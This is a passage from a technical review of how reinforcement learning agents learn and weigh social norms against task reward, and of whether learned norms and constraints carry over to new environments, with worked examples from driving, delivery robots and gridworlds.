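Time is a further difficulty with robots, because a language model that vetoes actions must run at every step for as long as the robot operates. A model that only supplies a norm reward is not needed after training. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, a 2025 review, describes a system with a veto for merging onto a motorway. A reinforcement learning agent proposes an action, and a language model checks it against the traffic rules and may replace it.

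Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) consider large vision-language models too slow and energy-intensive for real-time use on small robots. In *SocialNav-MoE*, they trained a smaller model to navigate around people, using a reward for semantic similarity, and report a good balance between accuracy and speed. They tested it on a dataset of navigation scenes, so the results don't show how people would react to the robot in a corridor.

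In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), the model drives and a separate evaluator judges its possible actions using symbolic traffic rules. For each action, the evaluator scores every rule that applies to the scene. The reward is the average score, plus a bonus of up to 0.05 for the share of rules satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did. The reward includes nothing for completing the trip, so the model has to learn that from the expert.

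Averaging makes each rule count for less when more rules apply. If the evaluator scores every rule 0 or 1, an agent loses 1.05 points for breaking the only applicable rule, but 0.105 for breaking one of ten. A car that runs a red light at a busy junction could lose a tenth as much as one that breaks a minor rule on an empty road.

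## What settles a conflict between a norm and the task?

Averaging the scores of several rules, as the driving evaluator did, is an arbitrary way to settle conflicts. Designers can be more deliberate: they can add the norm score to the task reward with a trade-off weight, rank norm and task in a fixed order, limit the amount of violation, combine several norms by voting, or have the agent ask a person. Each option implies how much task reward is enough to justify a given violation, but who sets that amount, and when, depends on the option.

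| Rule | Who sets the exchange rate | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The designer, or a person who compares episodes | Before or during training |
| Fixed order | Whoever ranks the objectives (no gain on a lower one can justify a loss on a higher one) | Before training |
| Limit on violations | The designer sets the limit, and the algorithm finds the price that enforces it | Limit before training, price during it |
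| Vote | The designer or a survey sets each voter's share, and a formula puts the scores on one scale | Shares before training, scale during it |
| Deferral | The person the agent asks | When the conflict arises |

### What a weighted sum cannot do

Suppose a robot can choose among three policies. The first scores 10 on the task and 0 on the norm, the second scores 4 on both, and the third scores 0 on the task and 10 on the norm. The second is Pareto-optimal among the three because each of the others is worse on one objective. If the norm has weight w and the task has weight 1 − w, the policies score 10(1 − w), 4 and 10w. The first scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or less, and the third scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or more, so one of them beats the second at every weight.

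As w passes 0.5, the robot jumps from ignoring the norm to ignoring the task, much as the Pac-Man agent did at its tipping point. Learning the weights from comparisons, as Peschl and colleagues do, doesn't help, because the policy still maximises a weighted sum. If a person preferred the middle policy to both extremes, no set of weights would fit their answers.

A robot could alternate between the first policy and the last, day by day, and average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. If only averages matter, the weighted sum has missed nothing. Averages may be enough for wear on a lawn, since the grass recovers on the days when the robot goes round it. They are a poor measure for a care robot that respects every refusal of treatment one day and none the next, because a patient whose refusal it ignored gains nothing from its good conduct towards somebody else. Where each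 episode affects a different person, or does harm that later episodes can't undo, a policy that scores 4 on the norm every time may be preferable to one that alternates between 0 and 10.

A limit on violations can select the middle policy. If the robot must score at least 4 on the norm, the first policy fails, and the middle one earns more task reward than the last. But the limit has to apply to every episode. The usual kind applies only to the average, so the robot could follow the first policy in 60% of episodes and the last in the other 40%. It would then average 6 on the task and 4 on the norm, which meets the limit and earns more task reward than the middle policy.

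A limit can also be impossible to meet. If every route to an address crosses some grass and the limit is zero, no policy meets it, and the constraint alone doesn't determine which violation is least bad. A weighted sum or a fixed order still ranks the available policies.

### A weight that enforces a fixed order

A fixed order of priority, or lexicographic order, compares policies on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words this way, letter by letter. In the example, this method picks the (0, 10) policy if the norm comes first and (10, 0) if the task does, but never the middle one.

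Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so they can't follow such an order directly. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, compute weights that make an ordinary algorithm arrive at the policy the order would choose. With one norm and one task, and the task's weight fixed at 1, the norm's weight W has to satisfy

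W > max [ V_task(ρ) − V_task(π\*) ] / [ V_norm(π\*) − V_norm(ρ) ]

Here π\* is the policy that the order ranks first, V is a policy's expected return, and the maximum runs over every state and every policy ρ that does worse on the norm. The numerator is the task reward an agent would gain by breaking the norm, and the denominator is the norm reward it would lose. For the parcel robot, crossing the lawn gains 3 points on the task and loses 4 on the norm, so W must exceed 0.75. This is the earlier threshold of w = 3/7 on a different scale. If the parcel is urgent and crossing gains 13 points, W must exceed 3.25. The method calculates this threshold instead of finding it by trial and error.

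Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any number of objectives in any order, provided the environment has finitely many states and actions. The proof starts with the two lowest objectives and finds weights that keep them in order. It then treats their weighted sum as a single objective, adds the next one up, and repeats. The environment has to be finite so that the ratio has a maximum. If a robot could save a minute however little of the lawn it clipped, the denominator could be arbitrarily small, and no weight would be large enough.

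Their algorithm has three steps:

1. It computes the policies that are best under some set of positive weights.
2. It sorts these policies by the fixed order and takes the one at the top.
3. It uses linear programming to find the weights that make this policy beat every other by a small margin, at the lowest possible total reward.

The test environment was a small grid where a car drives to a destination past pedestrians and patches of bumpy road. Safety ranked first, then comfort, then achievement, which is the task. The car earned 14 points for arriving and lost 1 for each earlier step. It also lost 10 on safety for each collision and 10 on comfort for each bump. The method's first stage produced 14 policies, and the highest-ranked one had a task return of 6 and no penalties. A policy that considered only the task earned 10 but had penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values.

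An ordinary Q-learning agent learned the penalty-free policy with weights of 1 for the task and 0.75 and 0.55 for the other values. The weights could be that small because each violation already carried a 10-point penalty. In the later journal article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) found that ranking the same three values differently led to different behaviour.

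The first step takes much longer as the number of values grows. In an artificial grid with one dimension per value and seven positions along each dimension, this step took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and almost 5 hours for seven. Reordering the values takes only a fraction of a second, though, because the algorithm needs to repeat only the other two steps.

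### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee assumes that compliance is possible. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which adapts an earlier version of the result, states explicitly that at least one policy must satisfy the norm. The 2023 version applies more widely because it requires only the highest-ranked policy, but that policy will still cross some grass if every route does.

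The weight also depends on which states the agent might end up in. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the method to a simulation that rewarded the agent for following instructions and rescuing people, and included a norm about pushing them. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent always started in the same state, but making the best policy ethical from every state required a weight of 3.56. An agent trained with the smaller weight could behave well until an accident put it in a state it rarely visits, where breaking the norm earns more reward.

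The same work compared a weighted-sum agent with one that strictly puts one moral obligation before another. The weighted-sum agent learned that it didn't have to set off on a rescue immediately to arrive in time. This counts against applying a strict order at every step, but less against the order that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use, which ranks whole policies by their returns and so allows a short delay if it doesn't lower the return on the top objective.

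The agent must also be able to observe the full state and learn the best policy exactly. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, say that such strict assumptions severely limit the size of the environments the method can handle. They replace the calculation with a search. They train agents with an algorithm that puts the ethical reward first to get a reference policy, then train new agents on a weighted sum and check whether their ethical return comes close enough to the reference. If it does, they try a smaller weight, and if not, a larger one, halving the remaining range each time.

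The test was a game in which five agents collect apples over 500 steps and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple and inefficient ones in 15%, so the inefficient agents depend on others' contributions to a donation box. Donating lowers an agent's individual reward by 1 point. The ethical reward adds 0.7 points for donating surplus apples and subtracts 1 for taking from the box without needing to. The search settled on a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient, while 1.72 was enough when four were.

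Without any ethical reward, all five agents survived in only 10% of games with two efficient agents and 66% of games with four. With the weights from the search, all five survived in 100% and 98% of these games, respectively. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual reward and added very little ethical return, so choosing a large weight just to be safe can have a downside.

The search also required seven training runs for each of the two games, with hundreds of millions of steps in all, and it gives a test result rather than a proof. The test compares only the total ethical return, so it can miss differences in which agents benefit. In the game with four efficient agents, the inefficient one still survived almost every time, but its individual return was −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. Agents lose a point for each step they spend below the survival threshold,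 so the inefficient agent probably got its apples later.

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the ethical rewards by hand. The same calculation works with a learned norm reward, but it then guarantees only that the agent puts the norm model's score first.

### Why a fixed order may be the wrong target

Knoks and Slavkovik welcome the separate reward functions in this work but object to ranking them in a fixed order. Their example is a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child. Saving the child matters more than keeping the promise, but if the child only wanted help with a kite, the promise might well come first. They report that most philosophers think the relative importance of considerations such as another person's welfare and a promise can reverse from one situation to another.

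A fixed order makes the car behave in extreme ways that few passengers would want. If comfort ranks above achievement, the car must accept any detour, however long, to avoid a single bump, and under the reverse order it must drive over any number of bumps to arrive one step sooner. These extremes don't show up when a weight reproduces the order in one small grid, because the longest detour there is short.

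Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating the task as one more ethical value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require only that some value rank above achievement, so the designer may put the task above comfort or even a more serious value. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the agent would then learn to resolve some conflicts against morality. They would find it more natural to rank the task last and let the agent choose the most successful of the moral policies. But that makes the problem of the endless detour worse, because every moral value, even a minor one, would then outrank the task.

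One reply is to let the ranking of values vary with the situation. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a design that ranks values separately for each set of conditions, such as road type, weather and passenger. Designers look for possible conflicts in advance and revise the boundaries between conditions as vehicles meet new conflicts. This answers the objection only as far as designers can list the situations that matter, and the ranking within each situation is still absolute.

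### Mandatory rules and a reputation

*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) gives written rules about safety and law strict priority over the task, so the agent can never break them. The agent can trade learned social norms off against task reward, with a penalty for breaking them. If the agent chooses an action that the written rules forbid, the system executes the nearest permitted action instead. If no action satisfies both kinds of norm, the agent has to break the learned one.

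The cost takes the form of a reputation ρ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the agent's task reward. At each step, the system measures the distance d between the chosen action and the nearest action that the norms allow. It does this separately for the written and the learned norms and converts each distance into an alignment score:

alignment = max( (τ − d) / τ, 0 )

The tolerance τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. If δ is the lower of the two scores, the new reputation is

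ρ_new = min( ρ + α(e^ρ − 1) + 0.001, δ )

A violation therefore immediately lowers the reputation to δ or below, while compliance raises it gradually, and most slowly near zero. The parameter α controls the speed of recovery. With α = 10, a reputation of 0 returns to 1 in four compliant steps, rising to 0.001, 0.012, about 0.13 and then 1. With α = 0.5 recovery takes 15 steps, and with α = 0.1 it takes 45.

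The agent then trains on an adjusted task reward:

- a positive reward r becomes ρ_new × r;
- a negative reward r becomes (2 − ρ_new) × r.

When an agent has no reputation, its gains count for nothing and its losses count double. The agent's state includes its current reputation, so it can learn to take that reputation into account when planning.

Varys and colleagues first illustrate this on a grid of 49 squares, nine of them lawn. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. A learned norm forbids walking on the lawn, and any step on it reduces the reputation to zero. They compare three routes by discounted return: a short one across the lawn, a longer one that also crosses it but violates the norm less, and one that goes all the way round.

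| Steps to recover (α) | Short route, on lawn | Longer route, on lawn | Route round the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (10) | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 (5) | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 6 (4) | 5 | 75 | 67 |
| 7 (2) | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 8 (1.6) | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 (1.2) | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 10 (1) | −8 | 6 | 67 |

When recovery takes four steps, the short route is best, because the agent regains its full reputation just before the goal. If recovery takes five steps, the agent reaches the goal with a reputation of only 0.26, and the return drops sharply. The longer route across the lawn is then best until recovery takes nine steps. The compliant route's return stays the same however long recovery takes, so a designer can slow recovery only until that route has the highest return.

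Multiplying the task reward by the robot's reputation has an advantage over subtracting a penalty, because a robot that arrives with no reputation earns nothing for the parcel, however urgent it is. With a subtracted penalty, the reward for an urgent parcel could outweigh the penalty for crossing the lawn.

But the return lost to a violation depends heavily on when it happens. The longer route keeps its high return because the agent leaves the lawn early enough for its reputation to recover before the goal. If it took the same steps on the grass just before the goal, it would lose nearly all of that return. Varys and colleagues therefore advise that, when the reward comes only at the end, recovery should take about as long as the whole compliant trip. With such slow recovery, an agent that broke a norm once by accident would lose most of its reward. Reputation also deters violations less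 once it is lost, because a second violation straight after the first only delays recovery.

### The junction study

In the main experiment, a car in a traffic simulator drives from west to east through a busy junction where traffic from north to south has priority. The car chooses its speed about 220 times per trip. Every two metres it earns 10 points plus the average of its last three speeds, and at all other steps it loses 1 point, so it gains from breaking any norm that slows it down.

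The written rules were a speed limit of 50 km/h and the simulator's driving model, which keeps vehicles moving as fast as possible without causing accidents. For the learned norms, Varys and colleagues trained a network to predict the range of speeds that human drivers would choose at each point. They set τ to 1 km/h, so a car lost its whole reputation if its speed was more than 1 km/h outside that range.

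| Agent | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| "Human" drivers | 217–225 |
| HAVA, recovery in 45 steps | about 225 |
| HAVA, recovery in 4 or 15 steps | about 200 |
| Written rules only | about 150 |
| Learned norms only | about 160 |

With only the written rules, the car broke no law but accelerated so abruptly that it did not have to wait at the junction. With only the learned norms, it accelerated much as the drivers did, but it went through the junction without giving way and copied their occasional speeding. With both kinds of norm and slow recovery, its speed differed from the drivers' by 0.8 km/h on average, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

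Varys and colleagues simulated the "human" drivers with the same driving model that enforces the written rules, using different top speeds and accelerations. The two kinds of norm were therefore bound to be largely compatible, and the study can't show how HAVA would perform with real drivers, whose habits may conflict with the law at every junction. The researchers also tried three recovery speeds and kept the one whose result looked human, which partly explains the close match.

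The comparison with learned norms alone is a little unfair because the researchers switched off crash detection and the simulator's safety rules in that version, so the car lost no task reward by endangering others. The simulated drivers stopped at the junction, and the learned norms reflected this. The car drove through because the time it saved was worth more than the reputation it lost. It might have stopped if its reputation had recovered even more slowly, but a hard rule wouldn't require tuning the recovery rate.

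Varys and colleagues acknowledge that HAVA can't distinguish considerate from inconsiderate behaviour if both are legal and both appear in the data. The network predicts a range of speeds, so the most impatient driver in the data helps define what is acceptable. Ethics shaping accounted for how common each action was, and they suggest giving HAVA something similar.

### A vote among norms

The rules so far work only if somebody can say how norms compare. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers an agent whose designer is unsure which ethical theory is right. The designer gives each theory a credence, a probability that it is correct. If the agent weights each theory's reward by its credence and adds them up, the result depends on the units. A theory whose rewards are measured in millionths of a unit has numbers a million times as large, so they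 outweigh the other theories' rewards in the sum. Theories such as utilitarianism, which judges outcomes, and deontology, which judges actions by rules, may have no common unit.

Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the scale of its rewards. They call this principle proportional say and implement it with two voting systems.

In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for an episode. At each step it casts some of them for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The researchers train the theories as competing players that each maximize their own value, which leads to tactical voting. A theory may cast all its votes for an action it ranks only slightly above the others, so a good compromise can't win if no theory ranks it first. A theory with little at stake in an episode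 also gains nothing by saving its votes, so it has as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. Training was also often unstable.

Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating the votes from each theory's Q-values:

π(s) = argmax over a of Σᵢ Cᵢ [ Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s) ] / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, and μᵢ(s) is the average of its Q-values over the actions in state s. The variance σᵢ² measures how much the Q-values differ between actions, averaged over the states the agent meets, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each Q-value is calculated as if the combined policy will make the later decisions too. This avoids the error in the Pac-Man orchestrator's payoffs, which were calculated as if each policy would stay in control.

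Ecoffet and Lehman write about ethical theories, but they suggest the approach could help balance other rewards. Suppose the task and the lawn norm have equal credence, and half of all parcels are urgent. Crossing the lawn gains 3 task points with an ordinary parcel and 13 with an urgent one, and always loses 4 norm points. After scaling, the task's vote for crossing has a strength of 0.32 on ordinary trips and 1.38 on urgent ones, while the norm's vote against crossing always has a strength of 1. The robot therefore goes around the lawn with ordinary parcels and crosses it with urgent ones. Multiplying all the norm scores by ten would change nothing, so the designer doesn't need to find a common unit for task and norm scores.

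Variance voting can also choose some compromises that Nash voting can't. If the middle policy in the three-policy example scored (6, 6), variance voting with equal credences would select it. It would never select a middle policy that scored (4, 4), because once the variances are fixed, the formula is a weighted sum.

No voting system has every desirable property. Ecoffet and Lehman cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a single voter decides everything in any deterministic voting system that meets two conditions: it never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, and adding an option never changes its choice between the existing ones. Their experiments suggest that variance voting is more easily affected by irrelevant options than Nash voting is.

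In the park example, adding a route that nobody would take can change the robot's decision. Suppose the robot has only one decision to make, with a credence of 0.6 in the norm and 0.4 in the task. It goes round the lawn. Now suppose there is also a third route, through the flower beds, that is no faster than the detour and scores −40 on the norm. This route makes the difference between the lawn and the detour small relative to the spread of the norm's scores, so the norm counts for less in the choice between them, and the robot crosses the lawn.

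Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the designer sets the credences in advance, from personal belief or a survey of the people affected, and leave it to future work to have agents revise them from experience. Voting therefore requires deciding how much each norm should count instead of setting exchange rates between rewards. People may find this easier because they don't need to know how the rewards are scaled.

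### Asking a person

With deferral, nobody has to decide in advance how much task reward would justify breaking a norm. The agent recognises a conflict, asks someone, and acts on the answer. The design AIhub describes includes rules for handing control to the passenger when necessary.

An agent can also learn when to ask. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing earns 3 points if killing is right. If both possibilities are equally likely, the agent's best policy is to ask a companion first.

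Knoks and Slavkovik find the moral theory in this example very odd. They also object that the agent asks only because asking raises its expected reward, so any resulting moral behaviour is incidental. If a wrong guess earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, asking first earns 2 points on average, compared with 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once. If the penalty for asking were more than half a point, the agent would do best to kill without asking. An agent that learns when to defer therefore still needs relative weights for the burden of interrupting someone and the harm of a wrong guess. The designer can avoid this by requiring the agent to ask before some kinds of action, but then has to list them in advance.

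Deferral also requires the agent to detect the conflict and the person to have time to answer. A parcel robot can wait at the edge of a lawn for a reply, but a car may have less than a second before it reaches a pedestrian. The car therefore needs another rule for the most serious conflicts.

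## Does a learned norm carry over to new environments?

Designers usually gather evidence about a norm in one place and then use the agent in another. Four things can change on the way:

- The agent reaches states that no demonstrator visited, such as a path half closed for repairs.
- It gets a new task, such as collecting litter instead of delivering parcels.
- The dynamics change, because the robot is heavier than the one in the recordings or the path is icy.
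- It moves to a community with other norms, such as a park where everyone picnics on the grass.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest use of demonstrations, copes badly with all of these. It trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without first learning a reward. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that such a policy is sensitive to prediction errors. One mistake takes the agent off the demonstrated route into less familiar states, where it makes more mistakes. The policy is also specific to the demonstrators' task and dynamics. A robot trained to copy couriers can only deliver parcels, and if it brakes on ice where the couriers braked, it slides into the flower bed.

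Researchers expected a learned reward or constraint to carry over better. A penalty of 4 for crossing the grass still applies on ice, and an agent that trains there can learn to brake earlier. But demonstrations often cover only a fraction of the possible states, and the reward has to be right in the others too. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that designers who trust a reward to extrapolate may be tempted to collect fewer demonstrations, which makes the reward less accurate. Even an accurate norm model will be wrong in a new community with a different norm, because it still represents the old one.

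### Rewards that fit only one environment

Demonstrations from a single environment don't fully determine the reward, and what they leave undetermined depends on that environment's dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) identifies two sources of this ambiguity. Changing the reward of a state that no policy can reach doesn't affect behaviour, and neither does potential shaping, which (without discounting) adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves.

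Suppose a park path forks, with the left branch going through a gate and around the lawn and the right branch crossing the lawn. The true norm reward is −4 for crossing the lawn. A learned reward might also add 5 points for turning left at the fork and subtract 5 for leaving the gate. These extra terms cancel out on the detour, so both rewards give the detour 0 and the lawn −4, and no demonstration in this park can distinguish them. If the park is mirrored, turning left leads onto the lawn. The learned reward then gives the lawn 5 − 4 = 1 and the detour −5, so an agent trained on it would cross the lawn, although the same reward kept it off the lawn in the first park. Demonstrations from the mirrored park would rule out the extra terms, and Villin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough.

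A learned reward can also fail in the environment it came from. Peschl and colleagues found that training a new policy on their finished AIRL rewards lowered performance. They give no figures, but they suspect that the rewards had come to depend on the states that the original imitating policy visited. The discriminator learns to score only what that policy does, and a new policy behaves differently at first. The problem can be serious enough to keep a new agent from learning the norm, as happened with the single-task reward from Glazer and colleagues' robot arm. MORAL depends on reusing rewards this way, but its agents still came close to their targets, so the loss was tolerable in those grids.

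### A constraint that includes the point of no return

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that constraint inference generally recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the set of failures itself. Every car should avoid hitting trees, but the states from which a crash is unavoidable depend on how the car brakes and steers. This weakens the case for expecting learned constraints to transfer more easily than rewards.

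In their example, an expert drives through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set F contains the states in which the car has already hit one. A car that is two metres from a trunk at high speed has not hit it yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. The backward reachable tube, BRT(F), contains F and all the states from which failure is inevitable, given how the car handles. (The definition allows for disturbances such as wind, and assumes the worst of them.)

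Their lemma states that avoiding F and avoiding BRT(F) lead to the same set of best policies. Any policy that enters the tube goes on to hit the tree, so a policy that never hits the tree never enters the tube. The tube also contains F, so a policy that stays out of the tube never hits the tree. Safe demonstrations therefore fit both rules equally well.

The theorem then identifies the rule that the learner ends up with. It covers a single round of the game that Kim and colleagues devised:

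1. The learner finds its best policy with no constraint.
2. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the cost

ĉ(s) = ln [ ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ]

where ρ measures how often each policy visits s. Both policies maximise task reward plus an entropy bonus, which gives every permitted trajectory some probability. The learner has no constraint, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The cost is therefore finite outside the tube and infinite inside, and the forbidden states are exactly BRT(F).

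The proof requires a perfect optimiser and an expert who sometimes visits every safe state, which no real driver does. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks relax the second requirement, because together they visit more states. Where gaps remain, the learner forbids safe states as well, so the tube is the best result it can achieve. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which builds on the theorem, describes one way that safe states become forbidden. If the expert behaves differently from the controller that the algorithm assumes, the algorithm forbids safe states that the controller would have visited but the expert did not.

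Qadri and colleagues checked the theorem on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a sluggish one by up to 0.7. Software experts that knew the obstacle's location supplied about 200 demonstrations with various starts and destinations. The researchers used Kim and colleagues' algorithm to learn constraints from the demonstrations and calculated the true tubes separately. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, with some errors where demonstrations were sparse. The agile car's tube nearly coincided with the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was larger. The researchers suggest that earlier work overlooked the difference between the tube and the obstacle because it mostly used agile simulated robots.

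### Better and worse brakes

A vehicle with speed v and deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Suppose the demonstrators brake at 1 m/s². At 2 m/s they need 2 metres, so the inferred rule forbids heading towards a tree at that speed when it is less than 2 metres away. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² needs only half a metre, but under the inferred rule it has to slow down much earlier. Qadri and colleagues predict this kind of over-caution whenever a constraint moves from a less agile system to a more agile one. In some cases, there may be no policy that satisfies the transferred constraint.

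A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 4 metres to stop from full speed. If it trains under the inferred rule, it learns to start braking 4 metres away, even though the rule only forbids the last 2 metres at full speed. If it waits until it is 3 metres away, it is still moving at 1.4 m/s with 1 metre to go. That is the edge of the forbidden states, and the robot cannot brake hard enough to avoid entering them.

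Qadri and colleagues expect this robot to be over-cautious too, unless the demonstrators were extremely agile. Their lemma suggests otherwise, at least if the robot has the same controls as the demonstrators but in a narrower range. Such a robot can't escape from any state in which the demonstrators were trapped. Any policy that reliably avoids the tree therefore also avoids the forbidden states, so the inferred rule adds no further restriction.

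Weak brakes become dangerous if the designer uses the constraint to veto actions from a policy trained elsewhere. At 2 m/s, the veto first takes effect 2 metres from the tree, but the robot needs 4 metres to stop. Qadri and colleagues don't discuss this use. They support their predictions about transfer only with mathematics and don't test them by moving a constraint from one simulated car to the other.

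To fix this, they propose learning a separate constraint from each group of demonstrators with different dynamics, then forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. If one group needs 2 metres to stop and another needs half a metre, both constraints forbid only the half metre nearest the tree. Adding demonstrators that can stop in even less space would shrink this zone towards the tree itself. They also suggest using features that don't depend on the dynamics. The constraint that Anwar and colleagues moved between simulated robots was closer to this, because they had retrained it on position alone, so it could not depend on speed.

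It can be hard to remove the influence of the dynamics from a learned social norm. Cyclists may keep 2 metres away from pedestrians because they cannot stop sooner, or because riding closer is rude. A robot with good brakes may pass at half a metre in the first case, but should keep its distance in the second. The cyclists' behaviour is evidence for the norm only if they could safely have ridden closer and chose not to.

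### When the task changes

Whether a norm carries over to a new environment depends partly on whether it is learned as a penalty or as a constraint. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two routes. The shorter one passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The demonstrators always take the longer route. A ban on the state would explain this, and so would any penalty above 1, say 1.5. In a new environment, the shorter route still earns 10, but the longer one earns only 8. An agent that learned the ban still takes the longer route, while an agent that learned the 1.5 penalty values the shorter route at 8.5 and goes through the state that the demonstrators avoided.

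Liu and colleagues describe the constraint in this example as independent of the reward and the dynamics. This is true of a ban on one named state, but Qadri and colleagues prove that a constraint inferred from behaviour generally depends on the dynamics. The example also doesn't establish which agent has learned the norm correctly, as was the case with the couriers who gave up 3 points to avoid the lawn.

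Penalties have a further weakness if the norm permits occasional violations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single shared penalty may be unable to explain behavior in two tasks, even if the learner knows both task rewards. Suppose couriers may cross the lawn on up to 5% of trips. One courier saves 3 points by crossing, another saves 13, and both use their full allowance. The first courier would always cross if the penalty were below 3 and never cross if it were above 3, so only a penalty of exactly 3 fits. The second courier would need a penalty of exactly 13. Even a penalty that fits does not enforce the limit, because it cancels the saving and makes crossing on every trip as good as crossing on 5% of them.

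Their method, CoCoRL, works without a penalty. It summarises each demonstrated policy by its average discounted totals of features such as metres of grass crossed and seconds of speeding. It permits any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. If one courier averages 2 metres of grass and no speeding, and another averages no grass and 4 seconds of speeding, a policy that averages 1 metre of grass and 2 seconds of speeding is permitted. This is safe as long as the hidden costs are weighted sums of the features and every demonstrator stayed within the limits, because an average of totals within a limit is also within it. CoCoRL works even if the couriers' goals are unknown and they pursued them badly.

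Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe from these demonstrations. The guarantee makes the method very cautious. If it learned only from those two couriers, it would forbid a robot that never speeds and never touches the grass, because the data don't show that less of either is better. More varied demonstrations enlarge the permitted set. If the demonstrators act optimally for rewards that are linear in the features and drawn from the same distribution as the new tasks, the expected loss of reward falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate.

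Researchers tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. In one test, the goals changed after the demonstrations. In another, each move had a 20% chance of being random during the demonstrations, but moves always succeeded afterwards. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies in both tests. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not consistently produce safe policies even when nothing changed, although one of them was given the demonstrators' rewards. The researchers also tested an imitator that had perfect copies of the demonstrated policies and used whichever best suited the task. It did as well as CoCoRL with new goals but broke the visit limits when moves were no longer random.

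In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then had to go straight on. In a separate test, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It consistently stayed safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the permitted set was small, training occasionally found no permitted policy, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction. The agents with learned penalties usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances, and committed many more violations on the new task. Lindner and colleagues think the size of the penalty no longer suited the reward. The imitator performed much worse than CoCoRL at going straight on, which nobody had demonstrated, and was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

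All these demonstrations were synthetic. The designers also supplied the features for the driving test, including indicators for crashing and leaving the road. These features describe the failure itself rather than the states that lead up to it, which helps explain why the constraint still worked when the other drivers behaved differently. A designer who has to discover the relevant features along with the norm cannot count on the same result.

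### Rules about order

Some norms depend on what happened earlier, as with the care robot that needed to remember a patient's consent. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tested whether such norms carry over to new environments. Its method searches for a formula in temporal logic by combining and mutating candidates, favouring formulas that reject many of the agent's trajectories but none of the demonstrations. An agent then trains to earn task reward while satisfying the best formula so far. The two steps alternate, as in Kim and colleagues' game.

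The simulated tasks were navigation, wiping a surface and fitting a peg into a shallow hole. One navigation rule was to always avoid red areas, and to avoid blue areas until reaching a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned nearly the same rule, with a minimum distance from red areas of 0.205 instead of the true 0.2. In the test environments, the navigation map was 1.5 times as large as in training and had areas in new places, the surface was wavy instead of flat, and the holes were tilted by 45° or 90° instead of at most 10°.

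In these new environments, the five comparison methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for one wiping agent that frequently got stuck at the starting point. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task but still broke the rule in 63.3% of the peg episodes. Most of these violations must have been slight, because the average degree of violation was very low and a single bad step was enough to count. The trained policies also accounted for some of the violations. Cho and colleagues chose one learned formula for each of the four rules and looked only at episodes that satisfied it. These episodes broke the true rule just 7.8% of the time on average.

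The comparison somewhat favors ILCL because three of the other methods learn costs for individual states and actions, so they cannot represent an "until" condition. Those three also did badly in the training environments, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could carry over a simpler norm. With ILCL's peg rule, a real robot arm inserted the peg into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°, after four hours of further training for each angle.

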